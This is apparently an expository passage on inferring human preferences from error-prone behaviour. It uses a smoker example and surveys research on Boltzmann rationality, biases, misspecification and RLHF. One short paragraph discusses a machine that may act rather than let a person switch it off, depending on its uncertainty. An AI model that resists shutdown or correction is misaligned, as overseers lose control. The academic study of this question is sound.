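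Doubling β halves the inferred difference, because someone who chooses more reliably needs a weaker preference to smoke equally often. At β = −1 she tends to pick the worse option, so we would infer from the same evenings that she would rather abstain. Her behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the difference, so watching her for longer would not tell us either number separately. Assuming that β is positive is the same as assuming, as earlier, that she does better than chance at getting what she wants.

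Getting the size of β wrong can be harmless because, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the inferred reward is then just a rescaled copy of the real one. But this holds only if β is the same for all of a person's choices. Suppose the smoker also goes for a walk instead of watching television on 80 per cent of Sundays. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout will infer that the two preferences are equally strong. If she actually chooses more carefully on Sundays, with β = 2, her preference for walking is only half as strong as her preference for smoking.

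We can estimate how strongly she prefers to smoke only because she sometimes fails to. If she smoked every evening, the difference in value between smoking and not smoking could be any large number.

Economists use the same formula but explain the variation differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, people always take the best option, but the observer can't see everything that affects which one is best. If the smoker abstained on Wednesday because she had a sore throat, she made no mistake. An AI researcher who treats the variation as error would call Wednesday a slip. With β = 1, the economist and the AI researcher would both infer a difference of 1.39, but only the AI researcher would have a reason to offer her a cigarette on Wednesday.

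Her friends would give a third explanation, that on some evenings she lights up out of habit without really deciding. Suppose that on the other evenings she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. She smokes on 80 evenings in every 100. If habit accounts for 50 of those, she chooses to smoke on 30 of the remaining 50 evenings, and the difference in utility between smoking and not smoking is ln(30/20) = 0.41. If habit accounts for 70, she chooses to smoke on only 10 of the remaining 30, and the difference is −0.69. Once habit accounts for more than 60 evenings in every 100, the difference is negative, which means she would rather not smoke. An observer who misjudges how often she acts out of habit can therefore get her wishes backwards, even while correctly assuming that β is positive and that she does better than chance when she decides.

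### When mistakes follow a pattern

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) warned of a similar case in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, where a model could accurately predict the behaviour of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, yet fail to identify what that person values. Their model of human error added false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting to the usual random error. Under hyperbolic discounting, an outcome d steps in the future counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience.

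Suppose a cigarette gives the smoker 4 units of pleasure at once and 7 units of harm a day later, and k = 1. In the evening the cigarette is worth 4 − 7/2 = 0.5 to her, so she smokes it. The day before, it was worth 4/2 − 7/3 = −0.33, so she planned not to smoke it. Without discounting, it is worth 4 − 7 = −3. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted values as what a person wants, so on their model she wants to abstain. This is a normative assumption, because one could also say that the evening's valuation is the real one and her plans are too strict.

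Some methods distinguish naive people, who don't foresee that they will change their minds, from sophisticated people, who do. A smoker who plans not to smoke at home might leave her cigarettes at work if she is sophisticated, but will carry them home if she is naive. Precautions like this are useful evidence about what she wants, because they are hard to explain if she simply wants to smoke.

In one experiment by Evans and colleagues, a character in a simulated town went out to eat three times. The character went to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once, taking a detour that avoided the doughnuts. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency favoured the doughnut shop and treated the café trip as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought the character preferred the café, with a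 margin of error of 7 points. These people clearly weren't just counting choices, but they were too evenly split to be much of a standard for judging the program.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated many kinds of error, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. A program that wrongly assumed these simulated people were Boltzmann-rational could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess about what they valued. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they never notice a larger one further away. A program that assumes they saw both will conclude that the small one is worth nearly as much. In many cases, a program that assumed the right type of error but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

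Errors can also make it easier to infer what people want. In a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whichever function they had, so their behaviour gave the program almost no information about it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Their behaviour gave about as much information as ruling out two of the four candidates. The program could benefit from this only if it had the correct number of planning steps for each driver.

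Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check an inference against it. If they had asked volunteers to report their rewards, they would have had to assume the reports were unbiased.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Instead of choosing a type of error, we might hope to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, illustrate the need with a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A program that assumed the error was impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

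Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans while also inferring what the person wants. They had to assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This wasn't enough, because the network could still model the person as reliably pursuing the opposite of what they want. So the researchers tried two further assumptions. One was that the person is close to optimal, which they built in by first training the network to imitate a perfect planner. The other was that the researchers already know what the person wants in some of the tasks.

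They tested these methods on 12 simulated people, some short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, who moved around small grids containing rewards and penalties. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. They then planned as well as possible using the rewards each method inferred, and measured how much real reward those plans earned. They also tested how well each method predicted the simulated people's moves in new grids. The last column gives this accuracy for the simulated person who made no mistakes.

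| Assumption about the person | Share of possible reward earned, average | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, neither assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method predicted people's behaviour best when it made neither assumption, but it also inferred their values least accurately. Better predictions therefore don't show that a program has found the right values, even in an experiment where right values exist.

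Learning the planner also gave worse results when the simulated person was optimal. The learned planners recovered only about 87 per cent of the reward, compared with 98.1 per cent for an exact planning program. Shah and colleagues recommended combining learning from data with what we already know about human biases.

### If the model is only slightly wrong

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human error, so it matters how much a small inaccuracy in the model distorts the inferred rewards. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that the distortion can be huge. When actions can vary continuously, as with how hard to press a pedal, there is always a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose rewards are very different from the inferred ones.

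To construct such a person, they change the model's behaviour only in a tiny range around the actions the observer happened to see. In their example, people with one extreme reward function are a billion times more likely to choose an action in that range than the model assumes. The range can be so narrow that this change barely affects their overall behaviour, yet the observed action becomes strong evidence for the extreme reward function. Real people are unlikely to have biases that match an observer's data this closely.

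Hong and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result. Describe the true rewards by a list of numbers θ\* and the inferred rewards by θ̃. Then, on average,

‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the person's real behaviour departs from the assumed model, and c is a positive constant. As the model improves, the limit on the error shrinks in proportion.

This result requires log-concavity, which roughly means that making an option more attractive never makes the person less likely to choose it. The exact condition is stricter, because the effect on the logarithm of that probability must also never grow as the option becomes more attractive. Our smoker with the strong habit violates this condition. Even when she strongly prefers to abstain, she smokes on about 70 per cent of evenings, so making cigarettes more attractive has almost no effect at first and a larger one later. The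 guarantee therefore doesn't cover the kind of mistake her friends think she is making.

In experiments, Hong and colleagues found that better models did lead to better inferences. They recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching it. As the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, their estimate of what the players were aiming for improved steadily. However, they only had to infer the position of the pad. They had already assumed that the players wanted to land on it safely, and in the smoker's case that kind of assumption about what a person wants is in dispute.

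### Forgetting, not noticing and still learning

Recent work adds more ways to explain a bad choice. Suppose the smoker promises on Monday morning not to smoke, but smokes that evening. *More Than Irrational* (2025) gives a method for inferring how imperfect a person's memory is, so we might conclude that she forgot her promise. The method assumes that both the person and the observer know how their environment works, and the paper describes its model of memory as probably too simple for realistic cases.

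*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers people who don't notice everything, such as a driver who misses an icy patch while steering between traffic cones. A standard method that assumes full attention has to treat driving over the ice as random error or as a liking for ice. Such a method may also overestimate how much a smoker likes cigarettes if she lights up while absorbed in conversation.

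A decision may also look like a mistake because the observer's records are incomplete. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) consider cases such as a doctor who noticed something about a patient that was never entered in the database. They look for the smallest change to the recorded information that would make the expert's decisions optimal. This is sensible if we already trust the expert. Applying it to the smoker would mean looking for facts that justify each cigarette, which assumes that she made no mistakes.

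A person may also be finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering they like thrillers. The first of the two types of learner they compare is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss from not having chosen the best option all along shrinks towards zero. An observer can do well at predicting this learner's best option by assuming it is the last one they chose, but can't recover the values of the other options. If the smoker tries patches, gum and hypnosis and settles on patches, we can't tell whether gum was nearly as good or useless, because she has stopped choosing it.

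The second type is a Boltzmann-rational learner whose estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. This person never completely stops choosing the worse options, so an observer who knows β can work out how much better one option is than another by counting how often the person chooses each.

Both models assume that people eventually learn what is good for them. Biechy and colleagues proved that confirmation bias can prevent this. A person who keeps discounting failures has some chance of choosing an inferior option forever. An observer who trusted that person's final choice would wrongly conclude that they prefer the inferior option.

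### Correcting for bias in human feedback

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns from their choices to score answers. If one answer's score is r₁ and the other's is r₂, the method assumes that a person prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))). This is the formula we used for the smoker. Developers usually use the same β for every person and question.

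Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, change β for each comparison. Another language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and they set

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

Here θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 has a β of 0.98 and a choice with D = 0.9 has a β of 0.02. At the start of training, when all answers have equal scores, three biased choices have a combined influence of about 0.05, against 0.98 for one unbiased choice. The smoker's inferred preference grew stronger as β fell because there was no other evidence about it. Here, other choices provide evidence about the same answers, so choices with a low β have less influence.

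Horter and colleagues tested the adjusted β on questions designed to cause errors. The best-known example describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers simulated feedback in which three quarters of the choices favoured the biased answer. Models trained with the adjusted β were significantly more likely to prefer unbiased answers than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

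The language model that judged bias sometimes got the direction of a bias wrong. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to find these cases and reversed the judgements. They could do this because the questions have correct answers. To use the method on the smoker, someone would have to decide whether smoking or abstaining was the biased choice.

Some apparent errors may come from requiring people to choose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, note that people who give feedback usually have to pick one of two answers. Someone who cannot rank a blunt, useful answer against a kind, vague one may pick the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such forced choices make a person look less than fully rational. They propose dropping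 the assumption that everyone can rank every pair. Their approach treats the reversal as a gap in the person's preferences, while the Boltzmann model treats it as noise, and forced choices alone may not show which is right.

Mistaking such gaps for errors can also affect whether a machine accepts correction. In the same paper, Benavoli and colleagues study a machine that can act immediately or let a person decide whether to switch it off. Deferring is always the machine's best choice if the person is fully rational, but if the person makes mistakes, the machine will remain under their control only if it represents its own uncertainty about what they want.

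### Evidence beyond choices

The smoker can tell us that she wants to stop. A program that uses her statement needs a rule for how statements relate to wants, just as it needs one for choices. The rule could be that she is honest and knows what she wants, but she may be saying it to please her doctor. She can also say the next morning that smoking was a mistake. That would help to label her errors directly, if what she thinks in the morning should overrule what she thought the evening before. If she also regretted refusing a cigarette at a party, we would have to decide which regret counts.

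Researchers can also ask people to predict what others will do. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied games in which one player chooses between two ways of paying both players. If the total is fixed, giving away a coin both helps the other player and narrows the gap between them, so we can't tell which the giver cared about. The researchers therefore varied the payoffs randomly, and asked participants to predict other people's choices as well as make their own. This let them estimate people's preferences separately from their beliefs about others. The typical participant weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. These estimates still depend on the form of the utility function, which Stanley and colleagues selected from 526 candidates. A function with no term for altruism, for example, would make kindness look like a dislike of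 inequality.

Some values never show up in a person's choices. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in their bedroom, although the stranger may never have had a chance to show it. We can infer this from other things they want, such as staying healthy. On this account, an outcome's value to a person is its worth in itself plus the difference they expect it to make to other things they value.

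De Font-Reaulx ends with a puzzle about someone who smokes only because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health. If smoking in itself is worth 3 to this person, lung disease is worth −100, and they think smoking raises their risk of disease by 1 percentage point, then smoking is worth 3 − 1 = 2 to them overall. If it really raises the risk by 15 points, smoking would be worth 3 − 15 = −12 to them if they knew. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help them smoke. Whether to use the person's own beliefs or accurate ones is a normative choice, and we couldn't settle it even with a complete record of what the person believes and values.

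Brain recordings have similar limits. If researchers found a value signal for cigarettes in the smoker, like the one for juice in monkeys, it would probably be strong on Monday evening whether she wanted to smoke or a craving was overriding what she wanted. To measure her values with this signal, we would have to assume that its strength at the moment of choice reflects what she really wants.

### Armstrong's plan for combining preferences

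After helping to prove that behaviour can't reveal preferences by itself, Armstrong looked for assumptions that would allow a machine to learn them. In a 2019 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, he proposes that our preferences lie in the models we use to imagine situations, where we label some outcomes as good and others as bad. What people do and say can both be misleading, but someone who knows they are lying still has the truth in their internal model.

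Each model covers only a small part of the world. Someone going to the cinema might imagine the trip with and without a friend and prefer to go with the friend, without considering anything else. Armstrong calls this a partial preference. The first and more important part of his plan is to identify these preferences in a person's head, and the second is to combine them into one utility function.

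This gives him a way to separate habits from wants. In his deliberately simplified story, evolution first produced creatures that act on instinct, like baby turtles that crawl towards light, and only later produced creatures that plan and so need preferences. If the smoker lights up automatically, her action may reveal no preference, but if she first imagines how calm she will feel, it does reveal one. She may also have imagined herself coughing at fifty, so an observer who found both thoughts would still have to combine them.

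By default, Armstrong would add together a person's preferences about the world. Preferences about what sort of person to be are more fragile, so he would combine them in a way that doesn't sacrifice any of them completely. Suppose the smoker wants to be free of habits and also to be easy-going company. One life satisfies these wishes to degrees 1 and 0, and another satisfies both to degree 0.45. Adding favours the first life, with a total of 1 against 0.9. Multiplying, which is one way to protect both wishes, favours the second, with about 0.2 against 0. A person's preferences about their own preferences can override these defaults, so the smoker could ask for her cravings to count for less.

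He prefers this untidy procedure to having people revise their preferences until they all agree, because the easiest way to reach agreement is to have very simple preferences or none. He wants a utility function at the end partly because it would be stable, and partly because agents without one tend to lose things they value for no gain.

Armstrong thinks contradictions between preferences are fairly easy to deal with, and that situations people have never considered are harder. For example, citizens may have one attitude to tyranny and another to democratic decisions they dislike, but no settled preference about an elected leader who starts to behave like a tyrant. He would therefore avoid futures so strange that our moral categories no longer apply. But he also designed the default rules to always produce an answer, so where a person has no preference, the answer will come partly from whoever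 wrote the defaults.
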